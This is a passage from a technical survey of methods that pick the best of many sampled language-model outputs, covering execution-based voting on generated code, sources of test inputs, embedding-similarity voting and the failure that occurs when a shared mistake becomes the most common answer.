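The faulty version has `range(2, isqrt(n))`, without the `+ 1`, so it stops one step early. For 1, 2 and 3, the loop doesn't run in either version, so the outputs match. For 6, the correct function returns 1, 2, 3, 6 and the faulty one returns 1, 6.

Suppose the selector runs the candidates only on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The correct and faulty versions then fall into one behavioural cluster, and fingerprint clustering returns the shortest program in it. If the programs are otherwise identical, it returns the faulty one, even if 49 of the 50 candidates are correct.

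Random inputs would probably miss this bug. The two versions differ only when the square root of $n$, rounded down, is at least 2 and divides $n$. Starting at 4, this happens for three numbers from each perfect square up to just before the next, or about 0.3% of the numbers up to a million. Fifty random draws from that range would include one of them only about 14% of the time. But the versions differ on eight of the numbers from 1 to 20, and a tester who tried a perfect square above 1 would find the bug.

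Tests written by models also miss parts of the code. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that generated tests ran 86% to 90% of the lines in the candidates but only 60% to 63% of the branches. Models tend to test the main path through a program and neglect its special cases.

### Four sources of inputs

Jiang, Yi and Zhu compared four sources of test inputs for HumanEval+. In the sketch-based method, a model first lists ten categories of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then writes five values for each. In the direct method, the model writes all the inputs in response to one prompt. The third source is a random generator that respects the argument types, and the fourth is the one to three examples in the task description. They used the same 100 candidates per task to test each source. The table gives pass@1 for fingerprint clustering, in per cent.

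| Source of inputs | 3.1 Pro, low thinking (139 tasks) | 3 Flash, medium thinking (142 tasks) | 3.1 Flash Lite, low thinking (164 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch-based | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Direct from the model | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| Random | 94.2 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Examples only | 95.0 | 86.6 | 90.9 |

The clearest difference is between model-written inputs and those from the other two sources. With 3 Flash, voting on sketch-based inputs solved 11 more tasks than voting on random ones and 15 more than voting on the examples. Sketches beat direct generation by only one or two tasks per column. This lead appeared with all three models and all three voting rules, but the rules shared the same candidates and inputs, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The task counts differ because Jiang, Yi and Zhu left out tasks where any of the four sources failed to produce inputs, and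 these may include the hardest ones to test.

Voting on poor inputs can be worse than not voting. The first valid sample from 3 Flash solved all but six of the 164 tasks, so it solved at least 95.8% of the 142 in the table. Voting on random inputs solved 89.4% of them. The tie-break probably explains part of the drop. When the inputs barely distinguish the candidates, nearly all of them land in one cluster and the selector returns the shortest, which may be short because it skips an edge case.

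### Training a model to find separating inputs

Contest problems allow far more inputs than short Python functions, and inputs that expose a mistake can be very rare. Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and gave each program a point for every input on which its output was the most common. They compared voting on the benchmarks' own test inputs with voting on random inputs, produced by running eight model-written generator programs eight times each. On USACO, a set of problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, voting worked much better with 16 of the benchmark's inputs than with 64 random ones. LiveCodeBench and OJBench, a harder contest set, showed similar gaps, and adding more random inputs did not close them.

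The Agentic Verifier is a model trained to look for inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. It receives a problem and the two programs, and can run code over several turns to see how they behave. It then writes a small program that generates one input.

The training pairs came from contest problems with reliable tests, and each pair differed on at least one known test, so a separating input always existed. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, attempted the task many times, and the team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 of its successful attempts. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model tries the task repeatedly and learns from a score. For a generated input $x$ and programs $C_a$ and $C_b$, the score is

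$$r(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x \text{ is invalid or missing,} \\ 0 & \text{if } C_a \text{ and } C_b \text{ give the same output on } x, \\ 1 & \text{if their outputs differ.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty stops the model from using inputs that the problem forbids to separate programs. The score doesn't depend on which program is right, so the model can learn without working out the correct output. This stage favoured pairs of programs that very few inputs separate, because random generation already handles the easy pairs.

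At selection time, the verifier looks for inputs using randomly chosen pairs of candidates, and those inputs go into the ordinary vote. They gave better results than the benchmark's own inputs on USACO and slightly worse results on LiveCodeBench and OJBench. Training the verifier also improved selection. With 64 inputs and candidates from Qwen3-235B, the trained model reached 82.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 78.8% for an untrained Qwen3-30B and 79.5% for an untrained Qwen3-235B in the same role. A random pick scored 74.7%.

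The verifier also found mistakes that a benchmark had missed. Two programs for the neighbour-removal problem passed all the official tests, but on the list of seven numbers one returned 159 and the other 167, which no legal sequence of removals can produce.

### Searching with a solver

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares programs without generated inputs. It uses CrossHair, a tool that follows the paths through two programs with symbols in place of concrete values and uses a constraint solver to look for an input on which their results differ. If the problem states limits on its inputs, the solver searches only within them.

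One LiveCodeBench problem limits the input to a list of 1 to 13 numbers, each between −9 and 9. All ten candidates passed the public examples. The solver then found that for the list 0, 0, −1, one candidate returned 0 and another returned 1. Further comparisons split the candidates into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

The search has a time limit of 15 seconds per check, and the method treats two programs as equal if it finds no difference in that time. It can therefore still miss differences between programs that are too complicated to explore. Across seven small and medium-sized models with ten candidates each, the method raised average accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 56.5% for a random pick to 64.7%. Part of that gain comes from first removing candidates that fail the problem's public examples.

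### Invalid inputs

Correct programs may disagree on inputs that the task does not allow. Given −4, the `divisors` function above raises an error because it takes a square root, while a simpler correct version that tries every number from 1 to $n$ returns an empty list. If −4 is among the inputs, the correct candidates split into two clusters, and a cluster of wrong programs can win the vote if it is larger than either one.

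Invalid test inputs do more harm when the selection method penalizes crashes, as the low scores of all-or-nothing voting showed. GenCluster, the contest system of Samadi and colleagues, deletes a whole cluster if its programs crash or return nothing on any input, so one invalid input could remove every correct program.

Samadi and colleagues guard against this with a second kind of generated program. For each subtask, the model writes 100 generators, which produce random inputs, and 100 validators, which check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system keeps generating inputs until it has 100 that at least 75% of the validators accept. This threshold lets a valid input through even if some validators are faulty. But one model writes all the validators, so if it consistently misreads a rule, enough of them could still accept inputs that break it.

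DS3 checks arguments against the function's signature, so it would accept −4 for `divisors` because −4 is an integer. For their training data, Ma and colleagues (2026) have a model write one checker per problem and keep it only if it accepts all the tests they already trust.

### How many inputs

Jiang, Yi and Zhu varied the number of sketch-based inputs for 3 Flash on HumanEval+, with 50 candidates per task.

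| Inputs per task | Pass@1 (%) | Average clusters per task | Average size of largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1 | 1.20 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 96.3 | 1.28 | 47.8 |
| 20 | 96.3 | 1.34 | 47.6 |
| 30 | 97.0 | 1.38 | 47.4 |
| 50 | 97.0 | 1.43 | 47.2 |

Accuracy stops rising at about 30 inputs, but the total gain from 5 to 30 inputs is only three tasks, and the gain from 20 to 30 is one. In the main experiment, the same model at the same settings scored 96.3% with 50 inputs, also one task away from the figure here. These results support using at least ten inputs on short functions, but give little evidence on whether 20 or 30 is better.

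On harder problems, adding test inputs involves a trade-off. Programs share a cluster only if their outputs match on every input, so another input can split a cluster but never merge two. Samadi and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 programs per subtask from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They called a program good if it earned the highest score any candidate reached on that subtask, labelled each cluster by the majority of its members, and checked how well the labels fitted the individual programs. With more inputs, the clusters became purer but also smaller and more numerous.

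Purity alone is a poor target, because if every cluster held a single program, all clusters would be perfectly pure but their sizes wouldn't help in choosing a program. Purer clusters also don't help much if there are too many to try, and an IOI contestant has only 50 submissions per problem. Rules that count partial agreement should be hurt less by extra test inputs, since two programs that differ on one input in a hundred still count as 99% alike.

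### Voting on the benchmark's own inputs

In the main test of functional majority voting, Launer and colleagues used LiveCodeBench's own inputs to isolate the vote from the quality of generated inputs. They add that a model can reliably supply inputs when none are available, but their experiment does not test this. Their gains over a random pick therefore come from a selector that saw the same inputs the benchmark uses for grading, so it could tell apart any two programs that the grader could. A user who has to generate inputs would probably gain less, since random inputs fell far short of the benchmark's in the experiment by Ma and colleagues (2026).

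*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) uses functional majority voting as a baseline and also runs it on LiveCodeBench's public and private inputs. Even with these inputs, on problems that were hard for Qwen3-8B, the vote could not select a correct program when the correct behaviour was the third most common or rarer.

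## Clustering and voting by similarity of meaning

Summaries and translations cannot be run, and even for code a selector may lack a sandbox or usable inputs. It can still compare the candidates as texts if it has a measure of how similar they are in meaning.

### Turning text into vectors

The usual measure of similarity compares embeddings, which are vectors of numbers. CodeBERT, an early model for code, produces embeddings of 768 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces embeddings of 3,072. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in the Latent Space* that training moves the vectors of related inputs closer together and those of unrelated inputs apart. The training data determine which inputs count as related, such as two paraphrases of a sentence or a function and its description.

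Cosine similarity measures the angle between two of these arrows:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96.

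An embedding model reads each candidate once, separately, and comparing the resulting vectors takes little computation. A model that reads candidates in pairs needs $N(N-1)/2$ runs, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*. For 50 candidates, that is 1,225 runs.

### Embedding voting

Embedding voting scores each answer by its average cosine similarity to the others. If $C$ is the set of answers and $e_j$ is the embedding of answer $a_j$, the score is

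$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(e_j, e_k).$$

Jiang and colleagues sample 64 answers per input at temperature 0.7 and embed them with SimCSE, a small sentence-embedding model. They cluster the embeddings with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and treats isolated points as noise. They keep only the largest group, which must have at least five members, and compute the scores within it.

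They filter first because an outlier can change which answer wins. Suppose four answers have embeddings in a plane, at angles of 0°, 10°, 20° and 90°. The first three nearly agree, and the 10° answer is in the middle of them. But it scores 0.54, while the 20° answer scores 0.57 because it is closer to the outlier at 90°. Without the outlier, the 10° answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

If every embedding has length 1, the sum in the formula equals $e_j \cdot \sum_k e_k - 1$, so the winner is the answer whose embedding is closest in direction to the group's average. Embedding voting therefore returns the most typical answer in the largest cluster, which may not be the best one.

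### Embedding-Based Agreement

Embedding-Based Agreement, the method of Ontalvilla and colleagues, instead uses agglomerative clustering, which starts with each answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their members. This produces one possible grouping for every number of clusters, from N down to one.

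The silhouette score then picks among these groupings. For each answer, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The answer's silhouette is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which is close to 1 for an answer well inside its cluster and negative for one that seems to belong elsewhere. The method keeps the grouping with the highest average and returns the answer nearest the centre of the largest cluster. The silhouette is undefined when there is only one cluster, so the method presumably splits the answers into at least two groups even when they all agree.

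The evidence on whether clustering helps is mixed. Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried returning the answer nearest the centre of the whole pool, without clustering. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem, Llama 3.1-8B scored 63.9% with or without clustering. They conclude that clusters add little, but Qwen3-8B scored 89.9% with clustering and 85.3% without it, barely above the 84.5% from a random pick. Jiang and colleagues found that filtering helped Llama-1B, which produced many off-topic answers, but not Qwen-1.5B.

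Avoiding outlying answers matters much more. When Ontalvilla and colleagues chose the answer farthest from the centre of the pool instead of a random one, Llama's score fell from 52.8% to 30.0% and Qwen's from 84.5% to 74.7%.

### Deciding when two answers mean the same

A simpler approach sets a similarity threshold. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, starts a cluster with the first answer and adds every answer whose cosine similarity to it reaches the threshold. The first answer left over starts the next cluster, and so on until every answer is in a cluster.

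The similarity threshold can change which answer wins the vote. For example, if the embeddings of answers A, B and C lie at angles of 0°, 25° and 50°, the cosine similarity is 0.91 between A and B and between B and C, but 0.64 between A and C. At a threshold of 0.95 each answer stands alone, and at 0.6 all three form one cluster. At 0.8 the result depends on the order in which the answers are processed. If A comes first, B joins it and C forms its own cluster, but if B comes first, both others join it. A threshold that is too low merges right answers with wrong ones. If it is too high, the right answers split into small groups that can lose to a larger group that shares a mistake.

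Azizi notes that two-way entailment could replace the similarity test. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A language model trained to recognise entailment checks both directions, and two answers share a cluster only if each entails the other. "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test would separate them unless the model treats them as answers to the same question. Entailment is a more direct test of meaning than the angle between vectors, but it compares texts in pairs, and there is no particular reason to expect models that learned it from ordinary sentences to work on programs.

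A third option is to ask a language model whether two answers are equivalent. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) mentions this option, but its experiments use only multiple-choice and mathematics questions, where a program can check equivalence. Its example of two equivalent answers is "The capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence with a friendly opening remark. An embedding model might place these some distance apart because of the extra words.

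As in execution voting, cluster sizes give a measure of confidence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the share of answers in the largest cluster, so if 16 of 20 answers agree, the estimated chance that the answer is right starts at 0.8. Till and colleagues instead use the entropy of the clusters, which is zero when all answers agree and grows as they spread out. Both measures can mislead when a question has several right answers. Azizi's example is "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three right answers, depending on the branch of government. A model that knows all three could look unsure.

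### Translation and summarisation

Jiang and colleagues used embedding voting to train models. For each input, they paired the highest-scoring answer in the largest cluster with the lowest-scoring one. They then applied direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the other. The tasks were translating German, French, Russian and Spanish into English and summarizing news articles and medical abstracts. The six models had 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

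They compared the method with two others that build the same kind of pairs. In self-judging, the model grades its own answers on a five-point scale. Entropy minimisation selects as better the answers the model was most certain of as it wrote them. The table gives some of the results. BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE-L (for summaries) measure overlap with a reference text, and higher is better.

| Model and task | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Embedding voting |
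|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, German (BLEU) | 16.42 | 18.34 | 7.32 | 20.19 |
| Llama-8B, German (BLEU) | 20.22 | 20.83 | 0 | 20.76 |
| Llama-3B, German (BLEU) | 6.35 | 4.78 | 10.52 | 8.71 |
| Qwen-7B, news (ROUGE-L) | 16.44 | 7.49 | 17.65 | 20.69 |
| Llama-8B, news (ROUGE-L) | 20.68 | 0.08 | 23.23 | 20.72 |
| Llama-3B, news (ROUGE-L) | 7.23 | 0.18 | 20.69 | 9.18 |

The main advantage of embedding voting was its stability. Of the 66 scores, two for each usable combination of model and task, 64 rose, one stayed the same and one fell by 0.1, whereas the other two methods sometimes ruined a model. Embedding voting also built the pairs in a small fraction of the time the other two needed. However, entropy minimisation did much better on Llama-3B, and Llama-8B, which was the strongest model on most tasks before training, gained only between a fraction of a point and about one point from embedding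 voting.

Some models improve even when the training signal is meaningless, so Jiang and colleagues also trained with the preferences reversed, rewarding the least typical answer in the cluster. Models trained this way always did worse than those trained with the normal preferences, and nearly always worse than those with no training. The scores therefore carried information about quality. This is indirect evidence that the scores help select better answers, since the experiment measured the models after training, not the quality of the answers that won the vote.

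The models were also trained on the inputs later used to test them, though without the reference answers. On four other translation sets, average BLEU still rose from 18.60 to 20.91 for Qwen-1.5B and from 7.31 to 8.19 for Llama-1B. As a side effect, the answers grew more alike. For Qwen-7B's German translations, a measure of how widely the embeddings spread fell from 22.4 to 17.8.

Jiang and colleagues tried four embedding models on translation and found that the choice mattered for the weaker generator, Llama-1B. With Qwen-1.5B, average BLEU rose from 15.1 before training to between 17.8 and 18.5 for all four. With Llama-1B, SimCSE raised it from 3.6 to 5.1, but with DeBERTa-v3 it was 3.5. Replacing the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN with mean shift cut Llama-1B's average from 5.1 to 3.9. Small minimum cluster sizes also tended to give worse results, because they split the answers into many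 tiny groups.

### Universal Self-Consistency

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the answers into one prompt, numbered, and ask the model that wrote them to "select the most consistent response based on majority consensus". The model replies with the number of the answer it selects. This method uses no embeddings. In one example, the question asks for a list of names and no two answers give the same list, so an exact-match vote would tie. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the other answers.

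With eight answers per question, this method scored about the same as voting where voting was possible. On GSM8K with Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary majority vote and 82.9% for a random pick. On BIRD-SQL, a set of database questions, it scored 45.5% with gpt-3.5-turbo, and execution voting scored 45.6%. On ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks in Python, it scored 30.1%, and execution voting scored 29.8% or 30.3% depending on how strictly it compared outputs.

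All of these selectors fell far short of a perfect one. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 53.3% of the BIRD-SQL questions and 40.5% of the ARCADE tasks, which are the highest scores any selector could reach. Universal Self-Consistency achieved less than a third of the possible gain over a random pick on each benchmark.

It also improved free-text outputs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a grading model rated 67.7% of PaLM 2-L's selected answers truthful, against 62.9% of randomly chosen ones. For summaries of government reports, selecting the most consistent one raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, to 40.2, from 38.8 for a single temperature-0 summary. Prompting the model to select the most detailed summary instead raised it to 42.4.

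The method depends on the model keeping count over a long prompt. Chen and colleagues found that when they raised the number of answers from 8 to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell and the model's choices matched the true majority less often. The order of the answers mattered little, since accuracy was nearly the same across five random shuffles of the eight answers. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) lists two more drawbacks, the delay of processing a long new prompt and possible bias in the judging model. The paper's own method appends a few trained tokens to each answer, which the generating model uses to produce an embedding of that answer.

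### Results on code and mathematics

Ontalvilla and colleagues compared their method with Universal Self-Consistency and with self-certainty, which scores each answer by the model's confidence in its tokens. They drew subsets of different sizes from a pool of 512 answers per task and repeated each draw 50 times. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval tasks solved.

| Selector | Llama 3.1-8B, 8 answers | Llama 3.1-8B, 64 answers | Qwen3-8B, 8 answers | Qwen3-8B, 64 answers |
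|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 66.0 | 66.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Embedding-Based Agreement | 68.7 | 70.0 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 70.0 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Self-certainty | 67.8 | 68.5 | 84.8 | 85.1 |

Embedding-Based Agreement kept most of its gain as the number of answers grew. Universal Self-Consistency did better for Llama with eight answers but lost about two points by 64. On MATH500, where each answer includes its reasoning, more than 16 answers from Llama or 8 from Qwen did not fit into one prompt. The judge in each case was the same 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and a stronger judge might count them more accurately.

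Ontalvilla and colleagues report gains over a random pick of up to 4 points on HumanEval and up to 17 on MATH500. Their detailed results show a gain of 4.7 points on HumanEval, or about eight tasks, for Qwen3-8B with 256 answers. The largest MATH500 gain came from embedding only the final answers, which raised the score from 52.8% to 69.2% with 256 answers from Llama 3.1-8B. Embedding the reasoning as well gave 63.9%, probably because answers that reach the same result in different words get distant embeddings. A majority vote on the final answers reached 71.9%, so embeddings are a worse choice than exact matching where exact matching works.

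On news summaries, ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.8 points for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B. With both models, Universal Self-Consistency did slightly worse than picking an output at random, unlike in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

The embedding model could matter as much as the method. For Llama 70B on HumanEval, a random pick scored 79.9%. With 256 answers, Embedding-Based Agreement scored 80.6% with Qwen's embeddings, 82.4% with Google's Gemma embeddings and 83.0% with the generating model's own internal representation of each program. More samples did not always help, since the score with Qwen's embeddings fell from 82.1% at 64 answers to 80.6% at 256.

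None of these experiments included execution voting, although HumanEval tasks are easy to run. The gains over a random pick therefore do not show whether comparing the programs' text works nearly as well as comparing their behaviour.

### Small bugs and different algorithms

As the `sum_even` programs suggested, embeddings have two weaknesses on code. A small bug may barely change a program's embedding, and two correct programs can have very different embeddings.

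Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, measured the first weakness directly. They collected 939 Python tasks, each with a description, a correct program and, in all but one case, four buggy copies of that program. Each copy had a single targeted edit, such as a wrong comparison or a loop that stops one step early, and failed at least one test. They then used 23 embedding set-ups to rank all the programs in the collection by similarity to each description.

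The best model, Gemini Embedding 2, ranked the correct program above every buggy copy for 33.1% of the tasks. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Ontalvilla and colleagues used as their main embedding model, did so for 21.4%, close to the roughly 20% expected from guessing among the five versions.

Recognising the topic was easier than telling the correct program from buggy copies of it. With the buggy copies removed, Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the correct program first 99.3% of the time, but adding back one copy cut this to 67.8%. The type and size of the bug made little difference. Putting two to four bugs in a function instead of one changed the error rate by at most 1.7 points.

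Kapoor and Khan compared programs with descriptions, whereas a vote compares programs with one another. The evidence on comparisons between programs is older. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) found that buggy code and its corrected version had high cosine similarity in the embedding models of the time.

The second weakness is that embeddings can reflect how a program is written as well as what it does. Sun and colleagues studied 14 models and found that those that kept more information about style were worse at recognising when two programs do the same thing. The same rewrite of a program could also have very different effects on models with similar search results. Li and colleagues also found that embedding models have difficulty telling whether two programs have the same function. Training improved the models when it used examples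 of look-alike programs that behave differently and different-looking programs that behave alike.

Together, the two weaknesses can make a vote worse than a random pick. Suppose that of 50 candidates, 20 are correct and use a loop, 12 are correct and use recursion, and 18 use a loop but stop one step early. Clustering by text would probably put all 38 loops together and return one of them. If the embeddings don't reflect the bug, that program has about a 53% chance of being correct (20 of 38), while a random pick has a 64% chance (32 of 50). Execution voting with an input that exposes the bug would group the 32 correct programs together and return one of them.

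The gains on HumanEval are still consistent with this. The text of a program that solves the wrong problem or stops halfway probably differs a lot from the others, so embeddings can help the selector avoid it. They help much less in choosing between two programs that both look right.

### Combining text with behaviour

Mahmud, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*, combine both kinds of evidence. They collect one program from each of 14 models and score every pair of programs $P_i$ and $P_j$ with

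$$\text{sim}(P_i, P_j) = \lambda \cdot \text{CodeBLEU}(P_i, P_j) + (1-\lambda)\left(1 - \frac{\min(n, d_{ij})}{n}\right).$$

CodeBLEU extends BLEU to code by also comparing the programs' syntax trees and the way values pass between their variables. The method uses only these two added comparisons. The number $d_{ij}$ counts the inputs, found by the solver-based tool CrossHair, on which programs $i$ and $j$ give different outputs, and $n$ is 10. The method selects the program with the highest total similarity to the others.

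Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the two terms with a request for a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. A correct version with a loop and a correct recursive version score 0.6 against each other on syntax and 1.0 on data flow. A linear search, which checks every item in turn, finds the same items, so CrossHair detects no difference, but it scores only 0.2 to 0.3 against them on both parts of CodeBLEU. A recursive version with wrong bounds looks much like the correct one, but CrossHair finds two inputs on which they give different results. This only lowers their behavioural similarity from 1 to 0.8.

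The table gives pass@1, in per cent, for different values of $\lambda$.

| Weight on CodeBLEU ($\lambda$) | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (text only) | 85.9 | 49.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.2 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| 0.25 | 89.6 | 48.4 |
| 0 (behaviour only) | 89.6 | 47.9 |

On HumanEval, the mixture solved one more task than behaviour alone. On the 511 LiveCodeBench problems, it solved about 12 more than behaviour alone and 4 more than text alone. CrossHair probably misses more differences in these longer programs, which would leave more for the text to add. The advantage of the even mixture may be slightly overstated, because Mahmud and colleagues chose the weight using the same tasks on which they report results.

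The ensemble beat its strongest member, GPT-4o, which scored 83.5% on HumanEval and 43.4% on LiveCodeBench. At least one of the 14 programs was correct for 90.9% of HumanEval tasks and 53.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, so the selector chose an incorrect program on only one HumanEval task where a correct one was available.

That near-perfect record is surprising for a method that relies on agreement. Mahmud and colleagues report that at least two models were right on 121 HumanEval tasks. On 28 others, apparently only one program was correct, and the ensemble found it 27 times. These counts conflict with their other results. GPT-4o and GPT-4 solved about 137 and 135 tasks, and all the models together solved 149, so those two must both have solved at least 123 of the same tasks. The conflict is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the claim that the vote can find a lone correct program.

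## When the most common answer is wrong

A vote picks the behaviour that the candidates show most often. Suppose a model writes a program with the correct behaviour with probability $p$, and programs with the various wrong behaviours with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \ldots$. With enough samples, picking from the largest behavioural cluster almost always succeeds if

$$p > \max_j q_j$$

and almost always fails if any $q_j$ is larger than $p$. The correct behaviour doesn't need a majority, but it has to be more common than each wrong behaviour taken alone. Functional majority voting bends this condition a little, because a program's near relatives add to its score whether it is right or wrong.

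### Two pools of 64 candidates

If 10 of 64 candidates are correct and the other 54 are wrong in 54 different ways, the correct cluster has ten members and every other cluster has one. Voting then selects a correct answer even though 84% of the candidates are wrong.

Now suppose that 20 of the 54 wrong programs misread the task in the same way. They outvote the 10 correct programs, so voting always picks a wrong program, whereas a random pick from this pool would be right 16% of the time.

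More samples help when the errors all differ and hurt when the misreading is present. If the shares in these pools are the model's true probabilities, then with 16 samples the correct cluster is the largest 74% of the time in the first case and 13% of the time in the second. With 64 samples, the figures are over 99.9% and about 2%.

### Why candidates share a mistake

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system combines the outputs to hide a fault in any one version. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions often failed on the same inputs. The developers had interpreted ambiguous specifications the same way, chosen similar designs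 and reasoned in similar ways. Candidates from one language model are probably even less independent, because the same training data shaped them all.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe inspected the LiveCodeBench tasks on which the largest cluster was wrong, in pools of 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. Their counts imply 112 such tasks:

| Reason | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Valid approach, but too slow for the benchmark's tests | 52 |
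| Incomplete program or one-line slip | 22 |
| Wrong algorithm | 17 |
| Overlooked constraint in the task | 14 |
| Several valid outputs | 7 |

A typical case of choosing the wrong algorithm is using a greedy one, which takes the best-looking option at each step, on a problem that requires comparing whole sequences of choices. Overlooking a constraint was especially harmful because many of the programs that did so agreed with one another. With those 14 tasks removed, the selector could answer 27.3% of the remaining tasks without an error, up from 15.6%.

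### The same problems fail repeatedly

Selection errors were rare in the 18 configurations that Jiang, Yi and Zhu tested, but they tended to fall on the same problems. Fingerprint clustering made 119 errors on 52 of the 542 problems, and 34 of those 52 had errors in two or more configurations. Errors spread at random would have fallen on about 107 problems. All the models were from the Gemini family, so the pattern may partly reflect what those models have in common.

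On the failed problems, the largest cluster averaged 25.6 of the 50 candidates, compared with 38 to 48 in general. Jiang, Yi and Zhu conclude that a correct program existed but its behaviour was not the most common. Some errors may instead have occurred because the selector returned a faulty program from a cluster whose programs its inputs did not separate.

The model's single answer at temperature 0 was correct in 88 of the 119 cases. But temperature-0 answers fail on other problems, and with 3.1 Pro on HumanEval+ they scored lower than fingerprint clustering, so they are not the better choice overall. The count of 88 also overstates how many distinct answers were correct, because the same temperature-0 answer was used for all three thinking levels. Still, a selector could fall back on that answer when the largest cluster is small, though Jiang, Yi and Zhu did not test such a rule.

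### How often the correct behaviour comes first

To measure the condition directly, Yoshiyama and colleagues took the 131 LiveCodeBench problems released between February and May 2025 and kept the 28 that Qwen3-8B solved at least once but in less than 70% of 512 attempts. They then ranked the behaviours on each problem by how often they occurred.

The correct behaviour was the most common on only 10 of the 28 problems. On each of those ten it made up more than 42% of the attempts, though in principle a 16% share can be enough, as in the first pool above. On the problem with the next-highest share, 29.7% of the attempts were correct, but a wrong behaviour was more common. On the two hardest problems, the correct behaviour ranked 21st and 37th. These results come from one model and a small set of problems, but the model's wrong programs behaved alike far more often than voting assumes.

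Functional majority voting did best when the correct behaviour ranked first, did much worse when it ranked second, and failed when it ranked third or lower. Yoshiyama and colleagues kept every program that tied for the top score, so unlucky tie-breaks do not explain the failures. They also note that extra test inputs can help by splitting a wrong cluster, but cannot make correct programs more common.

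Before the vote, Yoshiyama and colleagues also discarded candidates that failed a set of checks, and the results got worse as the checks became weaker. If a few reliable tests remove the most common mistake, a correct behaviour in second place can win, so it makes sense to run any examples given in the task before voting.

Test-Time Self-Play changes the model instead of the selection method. The model writes practice problems related to the target problem, and further training on them makes correct answers more likely. With no filter, this raised the share of correct programs among eight attempts by 35 percentage points. It did slightly worse than voting on problems where the correct behaviour was already the most common, and it barely helped on the nine problems that the model originally solved in 10% of attempts or fewer.

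### Training on the winners

A shared mistake does more lasting damage if the vote also supplies training data. Launer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 or 128 programs for each problem, and a program earned a reward of 1 if its outputs matched those that won the vote and 0 otherwise. In a second version, the target was the most common output on each input, even if no single program produced all of those outputs.

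| Measure (%) | Before training | After training, range over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| mean@64 | 30.8 | 34.4 to 36.9 |
| Functional majority voting | 41.2 | 38.9 to 40.5 |
| best@64 | 48.9 | 44.2 to 46.6 |

The average program improved, but the number of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. Voting also worked slightly less well after training. Training seems to have given single attempts part of the benefit of voting without making the model more capable. On problems held out from training, mean@64 rose from 31.6% to at most 34.5%, an increase within the margin of error.

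Launer and colleagues attribute the fall in best@64 to agreement on wrong solutions, which rewarded the model for its errors. This is plausible, but they don't report how many such rewards there were. Even if every reward were right, training that makes a model's answers more alike could lower best@64. The fall is also about the size of the error margins, although it appeared in all four runs.

### Popular answers from several models

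Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, describe a "popularity trap" in which many models produce similar wrong programs. They had ten open models, with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters, each generate ten outputs per problem. A selection rule then picked ten of the 100 outputs for each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the tests.

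The consensus rule took the outputs most similar to the rest of the pool, and its opposite took the least similar. A diversity rule started with one output of each kind and kept adding the output farthest from those already chosen. The table gives the number of problems solved, with CodeBLEU as the measure of similarity. In HumanEval-Java and Defects4J, the model has to repair a buggy Java function.

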